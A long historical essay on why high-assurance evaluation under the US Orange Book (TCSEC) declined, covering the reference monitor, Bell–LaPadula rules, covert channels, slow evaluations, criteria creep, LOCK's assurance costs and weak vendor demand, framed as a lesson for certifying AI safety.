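# Why high-assurance evaluation under the Orange Book declined, and what that means for certified or verified AI safety

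## What the Orange Book required and how few systems met its highest classes

The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book from the colour of its cover, was the US Department of Defense's standard for rating the security of commercial computer systems. The department published it in August 1983 and made it an official standard in December 1985. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced it in 1999. The official catalogue entry for the Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985), the family of documents that included the Orange Book, gives 1 January 2000 as the date of withdrawal. Under the Orange Book, a vendor submitted a product, a team working for the government examined it, and the product received one of seven ratings, from D at the bottom to A1 at the top. The three highest classes, B2, B3 and A1, were called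 high-assurance because they required strong evidence that the product's protection worked. For A1, that evidence included mathematical proof. Few products ever reached these classes, and after about 1990 vendors almost stopped trying. People who now propose to certify AI systems, or to prove them safe, would be asking developers for similar evidence, so it matters why this earlier attempt faded.

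### Computers shared by people with different clearances

The problem came with time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. Earlier machines ran one job after another, and defence agencies could keep them in locked vaults. On a time-shared machine, different users' programs and data sat in main memory together. The users also worked unseen by each other and by the machine's operators (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*). This mattered little in a university, but in the armed forces one user might hold a Top Secret clearance and the next only a Secret one, or none.

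Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) describes two Air Force units that, around 1970, wanted people with different clearances to share a computer. The Military Airlift Command ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally had to classify a mission, and it wanted people without clearances to keep using the same computer when it did. A data centre in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write models that analysts would then run on Top Secret data. Multilevel security means that people with different clearances can safely use one system that holds data of different classifications. By 1970, a Defense Science Board task force under the computer scientist Willis Ware had concluded that the technology of the time could not provide it if some users had no clearance.

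Two years later, an Air Force panel explained why ordinary testing would not help. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the panel considered what a malicious user with legitimate access could do by writing his own programs. "Tiger teams", groups of experts who try to break into a system to test it, had succeeded against every system they were known to have attacked. Fixing the holes they found proved little, since nobody could tell how many remained. A failed attack would also have proved little, because the team might just have been weak. The panel wanted designers to start from a precise model of security and build the system around it. It estimated that the lack of such systems cost the Air Force $100 million a year, mostly for duplicated machines and for clearing every user to the highest level of data on the system.

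### The reference monitor and the two rules

The panel's central idea was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data. It has to meet three requirements:

- nobody can tamper with it;
- the system invokes it on every access, without exception;
- it is small enough that people can analyse and test it completely.

The third requirement made high assurance look possible. Nobody can examine a whole operating system exhaustively, but an engineer might examine a small core of one, provided that nothing outside the core could undo its work. That core, called the security kernel, is the hardware and software that implement the reference monitor. An early demonstration kernel had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. Later kernels were much bigger. Honeywell's SCOMP (Secure Communications Processor), the first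 system to earn an A1 rating, had a kernel of around 10,000 lines of code and about as many lines of trusted software outside it.

Most commercial systems had no kernel, but the Department of Defense wanted to rate them too. Its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) therefore used a wider term, the trusted computing base, for all the hardware and software on which a system's security depends. This base can be small in a system with a kernel, but in an ordinary operating system with security added afterwards it includes most of the system and so does not meet the third requirement.

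The monitor also needs rules to enforce. Under discretionary access control, a file's owner decides which colleagues may see it. Under mandatory access control, the rules are based on labels, and no user can override them. The standard mandatory rules come from the Bell–LaPadula model, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed for the Air Force in the 1970s. Every user, program and file has a label made up of a level (Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) and a set of categories, such as nuclear weapons data. One label *dominates* another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. A program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's, and may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's. These two rules are usually shortened to "no read up" and "no write down".

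An analyst with a Secret clearance and no special categories can read Secret, Confidential and Unclassified files but not Top Secret ones, just as she could with paper. A program running for her at the Secret level can write to Secret or even Top Secret files, but not to Confidential or Unclassified ones. This second rule has no counterpart for paper documents, where the government trusts a cleared person not to copy secrets onto an unclassified sheet. It cannot trust her programs in the same way. If somebody has hidden a Trojan horse in the analyst's text editor, the editor can read whatever she can read, and without the second rule it could copy her Secret files into an Unclassified one for an accomplice to collect.

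Bell and LaPadula also proved, by induction, that if a system starts in a secure state and every permitted change of state preserves the rules, then every state it can reach is secure. This made the model attractive to anyone who hoped to prove a system secure, because an evaluator would only have to check that each operation of the kernel obeyed the rules, rather than imagine every possible attack.

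Real systems fitted the model less well. A program that prints everyone's documents has to read Top Secret files and also write to an Unclassified printer's queue, which the "no write down" rule forbids. Designers had to exempt these programs as "trusted subjects" and then show separately that each one deserved the exemption.

The other difficulty was covert channels, which leak data through the side effects of shared resources without breaking either rule. In an example from MacKenzie and Pottinger, a Top Secret program and an uncleared user can both open the same Unclassified file, and the system does not let anyone change a file while somebody else is reading it. The Top Secret program opens the file to signal a 1 and leaves it alone to signal a 0. The uncleared user keeps trying to write to the file and receives the secret one bit at a time by noting when the system refuses. Designers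 found that they could not remove all such channels without badly slowing the machine for everyone, so the Orange Book set limits instead. The Department of Defense considered a channel of more than 100 bits per second high, because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and one of less than one bit per second acceptable in most settings. Even one bit per second adds up to 86,400 bits a day, or several pages of text.

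### What each class added

Each class added requirements to those of the class below it. The right-hand column lists the systems that, according to Lipner, officials named as likely candidates in 1982, while the criteria were still in draft.

| Class | What it adds | Candidate named in 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; for products that fail the other classes | None |
| C1 | Passwords, and access rules that owners set | Unix |
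| C2 | Access control down to the single user, an audit log, and clearing of storage before reuse | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Labels on data, mandatory access control, and at least an informal model of the policy | A modified Honeywell mainframe system |
| B2 | A formal model of the policy, a search for covert storage channels, and a trusted computing base built from separate modules | Multics, as modified for the Pentagon |
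| B3 | A full reference monitor, stripped of everything not needed for security | A redesigned Multics that nobody had built |
| A1 | No new features; a formal specification of the design and proof that it fits the model | SCOMP and similar research projects |

When the Defense Department wrote the criteria, no computer company was selling an ordinary product that anyone expected to reach B3 or A1, which was a bad sign for the top classes. Honeywell sold Multics, a time-sharing system that began as research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the version named for B3 would have come out of an Air Force project that had collapsed in 1976 for lack of money. The candidates for A1 came from government contractors or from the government-contracting arm of a vendor.

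In the lower classes, assurance came mostly from testing. From B2 upwards, it came more from the system's structure and the analysis behind it, though the testing requirements also increased. The Orange Book's guidelines called for one to three months of testing and at least five new attempts to defeat the controls for a division C product, and three to six months and at least 25 attempts for division A.

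A1 required a *design proof*, which shows that a specification of the system meets the security model, but not a *code proof*, which shows that the program meets the specification. The vendor had to write a formal top-level specification, a mathematical description of what the trusted computing base does at its interface. It then had to show that this specification agreed with the model, by formal proof wherever tools existed. To connect the program to the specification, the vendor needed only an informal argument that matched the parts of one to the parts of the other. Early drafts of the criteria included a higher class, A2, for systems with verified code. The published version reduced this to a few pages on what might lie "beyond A1", and the department never added the class.

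The reason was that code proofs were too hard. One of the few successes of the period was the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of just over 4,000 lines, which was verified at a rate of two to six lines per working day. At that rate, one specialist would have needed roughly seven to twenty years to verify the SCOMP kernel alone, even if difficulty grew no faster than length. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite an estimate that fewer than 200 people had the skill to do such work. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles had tried to verify a Unix kernel in the late 1970s and stopped after completing 35 to 40 percent of it.

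Specialists disagreed about whether it was acceptable to prove the design but not the code. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who built one of the leading theorem provers, called it a "travesty of mathematical proof", because a proof about a design is no reason to trust a program that may not follow it. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI thought design proofs were the sensible place to begin. He argued that a code proof is worthless if the specification is wrong, and that vendors changed their systems so fast that a complete proof would describe a version they no longer sold. Neumann had the better case on where to put limited effort, but Boyer and Moore were right that an A1 rating left the running program unproved. The rating was evidence of a sound design and of a careful attempt to follow it.

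### The climb that officials expected

Until the late 1970s the Defense Department tried to obtain secure systems by paying contractors to build them. Stephen Walker, who ran computer security policy in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, then pushed for the government to publish criteria that commercial vendors would meet in the products they sold to all their customers. The department set up a centre inside the National Security Agency in 1981 to evaluate these products. The centre was later renamed the National Computer Security Center (NCSC). A vendor could begin informal talks with the centre while still designing a product. Once the product was available, the centre evaluated it formally and added it, with its rating, to a public Evaluated Products List.

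The rating covered only the product. Whoever ran an installation still had to approve it for classified work, and the Orange Book used the word "certification" only for the technical assessment behind that approval. The word now commonly has a broader sense, an outside body's finding that a system meets published criteria, and the rating was a certification in that sense.

The NCSC expected vendors to start at C2, which many existing products could nearly meet, and then move up to higher classes. Lipner, who reviewed the drafts for the computer maker Digital Equipment, recalls that NCSC staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". Vendors would add labels to their C2 products to reach B1, customers would discover they wanted mandatory controls, and the growing market would pay for the real work at B2 and above.

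The gap between B1 and the higher classes was a weak point in the plan. A vendor could move from C2 to B1 by adding to an existing product, but reaching B2 and B3 was closer to a redesign, because the vendor had to separate the security-critical parts of the system from the rest and then shrink them. The Department of Defense acknowledged that systems with security added on were hard to analyse and belonged in the lower classes, and that each jump between classes would take considerable investment. A vendor at B1 was therefore still far from B3, and would invest further only if customers were waiting. The Department also acknowledged that manufacturers would lack a motive to build trusted systems as long as many people saw them as serving only national security.

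### What vendors actually built

Lipner tabulated the evaluations that the NCSC completed from 1984 to 1998. There were 76. His annual totals, together with his account of where things stood in 1990, allow a split into two periods:

| Class | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
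| All | 20 | 56 | 76 |

Fifteen of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above, but they cover fewer than fifteen products because a new version of an old product counts again. The three from the first period were Multics, SCOMP and a secure local network. Only Multics and SCOMP were general-purpose operating systems, the kind of product the department mainly wrote the criteria for. After seven years of evaluations, the classes that the NCSC cared about most included only two such systems. Both had grown out of government-funded research of the 1960s and 1970s, and no one had moved up to these classes from C2.

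Twelve of the fifteen high-assurance evaluations fall in the second period, when their share of all evaluations rose from 15 to 21 percent. Yet Lipner writes that in these years there were "no new starts" on systems aimed at B2 or above. The number of evaluations could still rise because development and evaluation took so long. At least five of the twelve ratings went to systems that dated from the mid-1980s or earlier. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence data network, received its A1 rating in 1991, but its developers had begun in 1984. Two of the B2 ratings went to Secure Xenix, a version of Unix for personal computers that IBM had built in the mid-1980s and then given to a security consultancy, and several more ratings went to new versions of SCOMP. Digital Equipment, the last big vendor with a high-assurance evaluation under way, cancelled it in 1990.

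The claim about new starts rests on weaker evidence than the counts do. The Evaluated Products List recorded only completed evaluations, so a project that a company considered and dropped did not appear on it. Lipner had inside knowledge of the field, but he also had a personal interest in the account because he was the manager at Digital Equipment who cancelled that product. MacKenzie and Pottinger, who worked as historians and interviewed many of the people involved, partly support him. They found that developers were using design proof no more widely in the mid-1990s than a decade earlier.

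Few high-assurance products ever appeared, even in the 1980s when official enthusiasm was highest, and almost nobody began a new one after about 1990. The decline was in the willingness to start new products, since the number of finished ones had never been high enough to fall. The small number of products and the later halt may have different causes. A difficulty present from 1983 could by itself have kept the numbers low, but explaining the halt around 1990 also requires something that changed, even if the change was only that vendors had learned what the work cost and who would pay for it.

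Participants and historians have offered five explanations:

- Evaluations took so long that a product was out of date by the time it had its rating, and buyers chose newer products without one.
- High assurance cost a great deal to build and to demonstrate, and too few customers, inside the government or outside it, would pay for it.
- Computing moved from shared mainframes to personal computers and networks, for which the Orange Book's model of one machine with many users was a poor fit.
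- The criteria guarded against the wrong threats: the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) reported that their emphasis on preventing disclosure seemed excessive to many commercial users, who needed more protection against improper changes to data.
- The government undercut its own criteria, by waiving them in its purchases, restricting exports of the best systems and turning its efforts to promoting C2.

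## Slow evaluations that left certified products out of date

A rating covered one version of a product running on specific hardware. Vendors kept replacing both, so a slow evaluation could end with a certificate for something few people still wanted to buy. Marvin Schaefer, who became the NCSC's chief scientist in 1982, wrote in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* (2004) that the slow and overcautious process "ended up killing off vendor participation and trusted product development". His account is more credible because he was criticising his own organisation, but he had also clashed with the evaluators he blamed.

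### From application to rating

The NSA's Trusted Product Evaluation Program, which carried out evaluations for the NCSC, described the procedure in its *Computer Security Evaluation FAQ, Version 2.1* (1998). A vendor first sent a proposal describing the product's design and likely defence and intelligence customers. If the programme accepted it, evaluators checked whether the design and its documents were complete, and the vendor could get advice on filling any gaps. About five evaluators then spent seven to ten days on a preliminary review, usually at the vendor's offices. A product that passed might still have to wait until a team was available.

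During the evaluation itself, the vendor taught the team how the product worked internally. The team then analysed the design, ran the vendor's tests and added tests of its own. Senior evaluators reviewed the results before the product went on the Evaluated Products List.

The programme expected a C2 or B1 evaluation to take about a year from the preliminary review to the final one, not counting the vendor's preparation or any wait for an evaluation team. It said evaluations for the higher classes took longer but gave no figure. The one-year estimate was for a reformed procedure. Earlier evaluations had started before vendors' documents and tests were ready, and took longer while the vendors fixed them.

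Under the older procedure, Multics took 33 months to earn its B2 rating. Tom Van Vleck, one of its developers, collected records and memories from both sides in *B2 Security Evaluation* (2025). The formal evaluation began in December 1982, eight months before the Orange Book came out. The team tried to break into the system between February and July 1984, and functional testing followed in the summer of 1985. Multics received the rating on 1 September 1985. The final report appeared on 1 June 1986, the same month the manufacturer cancelled Multics. Multics should have been easy to evaluate at B2, because officials had used it as their example of the class. Olin Sibert, a member of the evaluation team, recalls "some effort" to write the criteria so that it could pass.

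### Arguments over what the criteria meant

The people who wrote the Orange Book had worked on computer security together for years and assumed that their terms were clear. When evaluators asked them individually what a phrase meant, they often gave different answers. Schaefer regretted that they had written the glossary as an afterthought and had never shown the text to anyone experienced in procurement or contract law. After August 1983, the NCSC's managers allowed no changes based on experience because they feared that reopening the text would delay its adoption as a department standard. Evaluators therefore had to deal with each problem through an *interpretation*, an official ruling on what a requirement meant for a particular kind of product.

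Schaefer, Lipner and Van Vleck record disputes such as these:

- A C2 system could limit its protection to "a defined subset" of its programs and files. What rules applied when a program outside the subset tried to open a file inside it?
- The system had to clear storage before a new user received it. Should it wipe a page of memory when the old user gave the page up, or could it wait until just before the next user needed it?
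- At B3, a file's owner had to be able to list people who must not have access. If the owner admitted a colleague by name but barred a group she belonged to, which entry took priority?
- Did login and audit requirements apply to operators in the machine room, who could physically reach the computer and its disks anyway?

Each ruling went through rounds of proposal, comment and revision, which took from weeks to years. Until it came out, the evaluation team could not safely tell the vendor what to do, because the ruling might contradict its advice. A vendor facing a design decision had to stop work or guess, and a wrong guess about the system's basic structure was very expensive to undo. Schaefer recalls several vendors who gave up on a product because its hardware had become obsolete while they waited.

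The evaluators were cautious because vendors competed with each other, and it would have been unfair to hold two of them to different readings of the same sentence. Senior staff therefore decided early on that evaluators should write up their technical decisions and treat them as a kind of case law. This had a side effect known as *criteria creep*. In Schaefer's experience, rulings always seemed to add requirements rather than just clarify them, and they applied to evaluations already under way, so a product could fall further from its rating while its developers were working towards it.

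Earl Boebert, who managed Honeywell's Multics security work, thought better drafting would not have solved this. In remarks recorded by Van Vleck, he says all criteria need interpretation, and evaluators interpret them in light of the threats known at the time. Because attackers keep improving, a vendor evaluated two years after a competitor faces stricter rulings and higher costs. The NCSC could have frozen its interpretations and accepted ageing security standards, or re-evaluated older products against the new rulings. Boebert says it never solved the problem, and that criteria creep "killed the whole idea".

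Vendors and evaluators argued about these matters in an online forum that the NCSC opened in 1985, which had collected more than 2,500 entries by 2000. Lipner quotes a 1988 entry that defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security", which was too open-ended for any vendor to design to.

He also describes a dispute over design documentation. The Orange Book asked for little of it at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding much more because they could not otherwise understand the products. Vendors hired staff or contractors to write it, but the developers did not use it, so the extra work helped the evaluators without improving the products.

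Inexperience slowed evaluations. Few people in the United States had built a secure operating system, and many of them preferred building another to checking someone else's. The NCSC and its contractors hired recent graduates, and vendors complained that these evaluators knew less than the developers whose work they were judging. Schaefer had hoped that evaluation teams would suggest ways around design problems, but they rarely did, because evaluators often lacked the experience and government staff had to avoid appearing to give a company contractual instructions.

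### Faults in the products

The products caused some of the delay and disappointment. The 1982 draft gave RACF, IBM's add-on for controlling access on its mainframes, as an official example of a C2 product. But in 1984 the NCSC gave RACF a C1 rating, the only one it ever gave. Schaefer, who presented the certificate, says that IBM let customers switch off the audit log to make their systems faster. Lipner instead remembers that RACF did not make sure new files were free of old data, and that IBM's engineers thought the necessary control would slow the system too much. Both accounts could be true, and in either case IBM had put speed ahead of a stated requirement. ACF2, a rival product that did clear old data, earned C2 at about the same time.

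RACF is therefore weak evidence that vague wording held vendors back, though it did show them that official encouragement was no guarantee. The NCSC had dropped its examples from the later drafts, and evaluators judged products by the text alone.

Evaluators could apply the Orange Book's requirements very literally. KVM/370, a research system that officials had named as a candidate for A1, ran several virtual machines on one computer and used a security kernel to keep them apart. The kernel could not track what individual users did inside a shared virtual machine, so the system failed basic requirements for controlling and recording each person's access. Because each class included the requirements of the classes below it, Schaefer concluded that KVM/370 would have received a D despite meeting A1's requirements for structure and proof. He thought that more A1 products might have appeared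 if the Orange Book had stated which requirements mattered most.

The two sides still disagree about who was at fault in the Multics evaluation. Schaefer told Van Vleck that the evaluators were in revolt and went out of their way to find problems. Sibert answers that Multics lacked things the Orange Book plainly required, including audit records of successful accesses and functional tests of its security features. He says that if the Orange Book's writers had meant something else, they should have put it in the text.

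The results support Sibert's view. The team thought of 106 possible flaws, investigated 84 and confirmed 70. Three quarters of the confirmed flaws were not exploitable, but five would have let an attacker take over the whole system. Sibert had expected to find nothing serious. Honeywell fixed the flaws that mattered, so part of the 33 months was spent making Multics safer. Another part was spent waiting because, according to Sibert, no evaluator worked full-time on any one system.

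Schaefer similarly reports that the team evaluating SCOMP for A1 found and corrected real technical problems but lost a great deal of time on imprecise requirements. In the top classes, evaluators also had little guidance on how much checking was enough, so they could always do more. In one A1 and one B2 evaluation, Schaefer pressed the NCSC's senior managers to break a stalemate and reach a decision.

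### How far behind a rated product fell

Suppose a vendor issues a new release every *R* years, submits one for evaluation on the day it goes on sale, and waits *T* years for the rating. By then the vendor has issued *T*/*R* newer releases. Assuming hardware performance doubles every two years, new machines are 2^(*T*/2) times as fast as the one named in the rating.

| Evaluation | *T* in years | Releases behind, one a year | Releases behind, two a year | New hardware is faster by |
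|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 or B1, as the programme expected in 1998 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 times |
| Multics at B2 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 5.5 | 2.6 times |
| A five-year evaluation | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5.7 times |

These figures are for the day the rating arrives, when the rated version is least out of date. If the vendor then submits its newest release, the evaluation takes another *T* years, by which time the version already rated is 2*T*/*R* releases old. With yearly releases and a five-year evaluation, customers who insist on a rating are always five to ten releases behind everyone else.

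In practice the gap could be smaller. Vendors kept changing products during evaluation to fix what the team found, although each change meant more for the team to check. They could also apply before the product was on sale. A vendor that starts *E* years before release gets its rating only (*T* − *E*)/*R* releases late. In 1998 the Trusted Product Evaluation Program recommended holding the preliminary review of a C2 or B1 product about eight months before release. With a one-year evaluation, the rating would come about four months after the product went on sale.

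Delays could be much longer for products seeking A1, the highest rating. Blacker took seven years from the start of development to its A1 rating in 1991. If evaluation took five of those years, the hardware would have fallen behind by the factor of 5.7 in the table. Blacker could survive this because the Defense Department wanted it for a particular network and had no newer commercial rival to buy instead, but a company selling to the general market had no such protection.

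Daniel Faigin, who wrote software tools for the evaluators, said in *Musings on a Book of Orange* (2013) that the evaluation process "took far too long". A reader who had been involved in the 1980s replied that rated products were typically years behind the market, and that most were rated only in configurations too limited for real use.

### Carrying a rating over to a new version

The NCSC introduced the Ratings Maintenance Program (RAMP) in the late 1980s to address this problem. It published the rules in the *Rating Maintenance Phase Program Document* (1989) and issued a second version in 1995. Under RAMP, a vendor employee trained as a security analyst examined every change to a rated product as the developers made it. The vendor then presented the changes and the analysis to a board of senior evaluators, who recommended whether the new version should keep the rating. This shifted most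 of the work from the government to the vendor and was supposed to take far less time than a new evaluation, reducing *T* for every version after the first.

At first the NCSC offered RAMP only up to B1. Schaefer says that when he left, staff had not yet agreed on how to apply it at B2 and above. He does not give their reasons, but the criteria suggest some. A C2 rating depends largely on features that a vendor can retest after a change. A B2 rating also depends on properties of the whole system, which a small change can upset. For example, a new "disk full" error message could open a covert channel without any change to the access controls, because one program can fill the disk to signal to another. At A1, a change to the system's interface could mean revising the formal specification and its proof. The NCSC would have had to let a vendor's own employee judge the effects of such changes.

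Multics suggests that a vendor could change a certified product and keep its rating, but that doing so took a lot of work. Gary Dixon, who reviewed security changes to Multics for about two years after its main development office closed, told Van Vleck how the system kept its B2 rating. Each change to the security software went through the normal code review, then a separate review by people trained in the B2 requirements, and then a set of security tests. The B2 reviewers also checked the test output. Dixon recalls few problems, all minor. But Multics had been cancelled by then, and a vendor still adding features would have had many more changes to review.

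### Whether delay drove vendors away

Delay alone was not enough to drive vendors away, since they kept submitting products for the lower classes, C2 and B1. These vendors met the same slow rulings, and most of the disputes that Lipner describes concerned their products. Yet the number of C2 and B1 evaluations rose from 16 in 1984–1990 to 44 in 1991–1998, although repeat evaluations of the same products account for part of the rise.

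This evidence does not rule out delay as a cause, because vendors in the lower classes had shorter evaluations and could use RAMP. Vendors may tolerate a one-year wait but not a three-year one. The timing also fits reasonably well. Evaluations were slow from the beginning, but vendors needed several years of experience to find out how slow, which could explain why projects stopped around 1990 and not earlier.

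Schaefer put most of the blame on uncertainty about time and cost, rather than on the length of the process, and there is a good argument for this. A vendor who knows that an evaluation will take two years can start two years before release and have the rating on the first day of sales. Suppose instead that it will take either one year or three, with equal probability. The average is still two years, but if the vendor starts two years before release, half the time the rating will arrive a year late. The other half, it will arrive a year early, which gains the vendor nothing because the product isn't on sale yet. Starting three years early avoids the risk only if the design is ready by then. Meanwhile the company has to pay a specialist team that brings in no revenue.

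Uncertainty about rulings also hurt vendors more in the higher classes. After an adverse ruling on a C2 product, the vendor could often add a missing feature or write another document, but at B2 or B3 it might have to restructure the core of the system. The same months of uncertainty therefore put much more money at risk, which helps explain why vendors tolerated evaluation in the lower classes but avoided it in the higher ones.

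Slow evaluations could also hold back demand for rated products. When the Air Force wanted to require a B2 operating system in one purchase, Multics was the only one on the list, and no other vendor could earn the rating in time. The procurement officer called the requirement anticompetitive and refused to allow it. Having so few rated products made it harder for buyers to require the class, which gave vendors less reason to seek the rating.

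Slow evaluation hurts a vendor only through lost sales. Lipner thinks there were few to lose, and attributes the shortage of products at B2 and above mainly to weak demand. The history of Secure Xenix partly supports him. IBM decided that the product was not worth selling, but the consultancy that took it over got it through the slow evaluation process twice.

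## The cost of assurance and the shortage of buyers

A vendor might accept a slow evaluation if enough customers would buy the product to cover its cost. The most detailed account of that cost comes from LOCK, the Logical Coprocessing Kernel, a system that the NCSC commissioned in 1987 to meet or exceed the A1 requirements. Because the government was paying, the contractor had to keep audited records of staff hours. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) uses the records from 1987 to 1992 to separate the cost of assurance from the cost of the software.

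### What the LOCK time records show

Honeywell won the LOCK contract and in 1989 spun off the team as a new company, Secure Computing, where Smith worked. By 1992 the project had cost about $23 million. The team had written a trusted computing base of about 116,000 lines of code, software to encrypt the system's disks, and a version of Unix, called LOCK/ix, that ran outside the trusted base. Staff booked their time to more than 300 separate tasks, which Smith grouped as follows:

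| Software activity | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System engineering | 28,848 | 14% |
| Writing the trusted computing base | 64,448 | 30% |
| Formal assurance of the trusted computing base | 37,581 | 18% |
| LOCK/ix | 18,250 | 9% |
| Encryption software | 19,490 | 9% |
| Assurance of the encryption software | 6,582 | 3% |
| Integration and testing | 36,192 | 17% |
| Total | 211,391 | 100% |

The formal assurance was the extra work that A1 required. Mathematicians wrote a model of the security policy and a specification of the trusted computing base in Gypsy, a language with its own theorem-proving software. They proved that the specification agreed with the policy, looked for covert channels, and compared parts of the program with the specification. This work added 58 percent to the 64,448 hours spent on the security-critical software, and about 22 percent to the hours spent on all the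 other software work in the project. Smith's own project-wide figure is 26 percent because he includes the assurance of the encryption software, which the government required under separate rules for military cryptography.

The 58 percent is probably too high in one respect, because the total it is measured against leaves out some of the system engineering and testing hours that also belonged to the trusted computing base. It is too low in other respects, because the team compared the specification with the code only for the data structures and two of the system's services, and never went through an A1 evaluation. Secure Computing was a struggling young company and could not risk the expense of one. Smith (2013) recalls in *TCSEC*, the notes for a conference talk, that the team had expected the National Security Agency to pay for the evaluation, but the agency was not prepared to.

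The programmers also had to follow a rigorous specification, which may have slowed the "ordinary" coding. They produced 1.8 lines of code an hour for the trusted computing base, compared with about four for the core of LOCK/ix, although the LOCK/ix programmers started from an existing Unix.

Roger Schell, the NCSC's first deputy director, told Smith that LOCK's figures looked nothing like those he had seen on other A1 projects, particularly Blacker. Schell concluded that the LOCK team had not followed the A1 process correctly. Smith disagrees, and says that Schell had no documents to support his own figures. No one has published comparable records from another project, so LOCK's figures may not be typical.

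Still, 58 percent is a smaller premium than A1's reputation might suggest. Finding the people may have been harder than paying for their hours. According to Smith, productive members of a formal assurance team usually had a graduate degree, and experienced leaders were very rare, whereas any high-technology town had plenty of software testers. Some of this scarce talent was wasted because of the tools' limitations. About 61 percent of the Gypsy text consisted of lemmas, intermediate results that the mathematicians had to supply for the prover to complete its proofs. The proofs ran so slowly that one mathematician kept three computers busy at once. Some of the team doubted that Gypsy's proof checking was sound, but the machine proofs were too long to check by hand. The team had more success with shorter proofs written for other mathematicians to read.

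### The errors that the formal work found

Smith also recorded which activities uncovered the flaws in LOCK's multilevel security:

| Activity | Share of multilevel security flaws found | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing system specifications | 21% | 19% |
| Writing formal specifications | 25% | 27% |
| Comparing specification with code | 18% | 12% |
| Proof | 25% | 8% |
| Integration and testing | 11% | 34% |

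The formal work, which covers the three middle rows, found 68 percent of these flaws in 47 percent of the hours. The proofs took only 8 percent of the hours, but the team had to write the formal specifications first. The comparison is also unfair to testing, because testers looked for faults of every kind and the table counts only those in multilevel security. The team did not systematically test every kind of access between security levels on LOCK. When it did so on a later project, the tests exposed numerous flaws.

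That later project was the Standard Mail Guard, a machine built on LOCK that passed e-mail between Secret and unclassified networks. Over one 90-day period, the developers, testers and mathematicians found about 205 flaws. The mathematicians found 39 of them, or 19 percent, with a third to a half as much effort as the testers. Only 24 of the flaws involved multilevel security, which the mathematicians were looking for.

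Customers also need a machine that stays running. Smith writes that the formally assured LOCK was too unreliable for serious use, and that about half the development work on the Mail Guard went into making it faster and more dependable. The proofs also had a more basic gap, because the Guard's main software had to bypass the multilevel controls to do its job of moving messages between levels. At first, the formal analysis showed only that the system enforced its rules except where privileged software bypassed them. In later releases, the team extended the formal policy to cover the Guard's own behaviour. The cost of proof therefore came on top of the full cost of thorough testing.

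### Why A1 stopped at the design

Proving the code would have taken far more work. Specialists on the Encrypted Packet Interface had managed two to six verified lines per working day. At that rate, verifying LOCK's trusted computing base would have taken between 155,000 and 464,000 hours, or roughly 80 to 230 years of one person's work. LOCK's programmers spent 64,448 hours designing, writing and unit-testing it. The estimate is crude, because the two projects may have counted lines differently and each line may be harder to verify in a program of this size.

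Schaefer and the others who wrote the Orange Book did not have this productivity figure, which dates from 1987, but they knew the problem. In 1979 Grace Nibaldi of the Mitre Corporation, a government-funded research centre, had proposed a scale whose upper levels required proof of the source code and then analysis of the compiled program. A year later Stephen Walker wrote that the supply of trusted systems depended more on progress in verification than on any other activity, and he made verification the main technology his programme funded. Progress remained slow. The Orange Book's draft of May 1982 placed class A2, which required code proof, well beyond the state of the art. Schaefer says he and his colleagues dropped the class in 1983 because it made no sense to publish requirements that nobody could meet and that would need rewriting if code proof ever became practical.

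The LOCK figures are relevant to the dispute over whether a design proof was worth doing without a code proof. Peter Neumann thought the purpose of a design proof was to expose design mistakes, and the proofs on LOCK did so efficiently. But they would have been more useful earlier. The team finished them when the coding was almost complete, so the mistakes they exposed were more disruptive to fix than those found by testing.

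Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore particularly distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code and another wrote the specifications. The System Development Corporation, a defence contractor, had this problem. MacKenzie and Pottinger recount that its programmers could not follow the formal specifications, so the company gave the work to mathematicians, who fell behind. Eventually the mathematicians were deriving the specification from the finished code, which meant that a proof about it could not have guided the design. On Blacker, the company avoided the problem by teaching the programmers the notation and having the mathematicians review the code.

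LOCK's results support Boyer and Moore on this point too. The team found 18 percent of the multilevel security flaws by comparing the specification with the code, even though it compared only part of the program. A design proof was therefore worth paying for only if the vendor also paid people to check that the program followed the design.

### Who would buy the result

The government had paid for LOCK, but under the Orange Book it expected vendors to pay for development themselves. According to Chokhani (1992), manufacturers designed and developed trusted products with their own money, while the NCSC spent public money on its side of the evaluations. Vendors had to recover what they spent from sales.

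SCOMP, the first A1 system, sold fewer than 30 units in its original version and never broke even, according to an interview by MacKenzie and Pottinger. When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that the market for an A1 system would be at most 5 percent larger than for a B3 one. Honeywell stopped the formal work and aimed for B3.

A rough calculation suggests that moving from B3 to A1 would not have paid for itself. On LOCK, the formal work added 22 percent to the other software work. Suppose that A1 added the same percentage to the cost of developing a B3 product and increased its sales by 5 percent. A1 would pay for itself only if the product's sales, after manufacturing costs, brought in at least 4.4 times its development cost. SCOMP had not even earned back its development cost. The 5 percent was one company's guess about the step from B3 to A1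 alone, but the true figure would have had to be several times higher to make A1 worthwhile.

IBM, one of the largest vendors, reached a similar conclusion one class lower when it gave away Secure Xenix. Walker, who had persuaded the government to rely on commercial vendors, took the product over through his consultancy, Trusted Information Systems. Around 1990 IBM told a National Research Council committee that it planned to raise its main operating systems to B1 but was reluctant to go higher.

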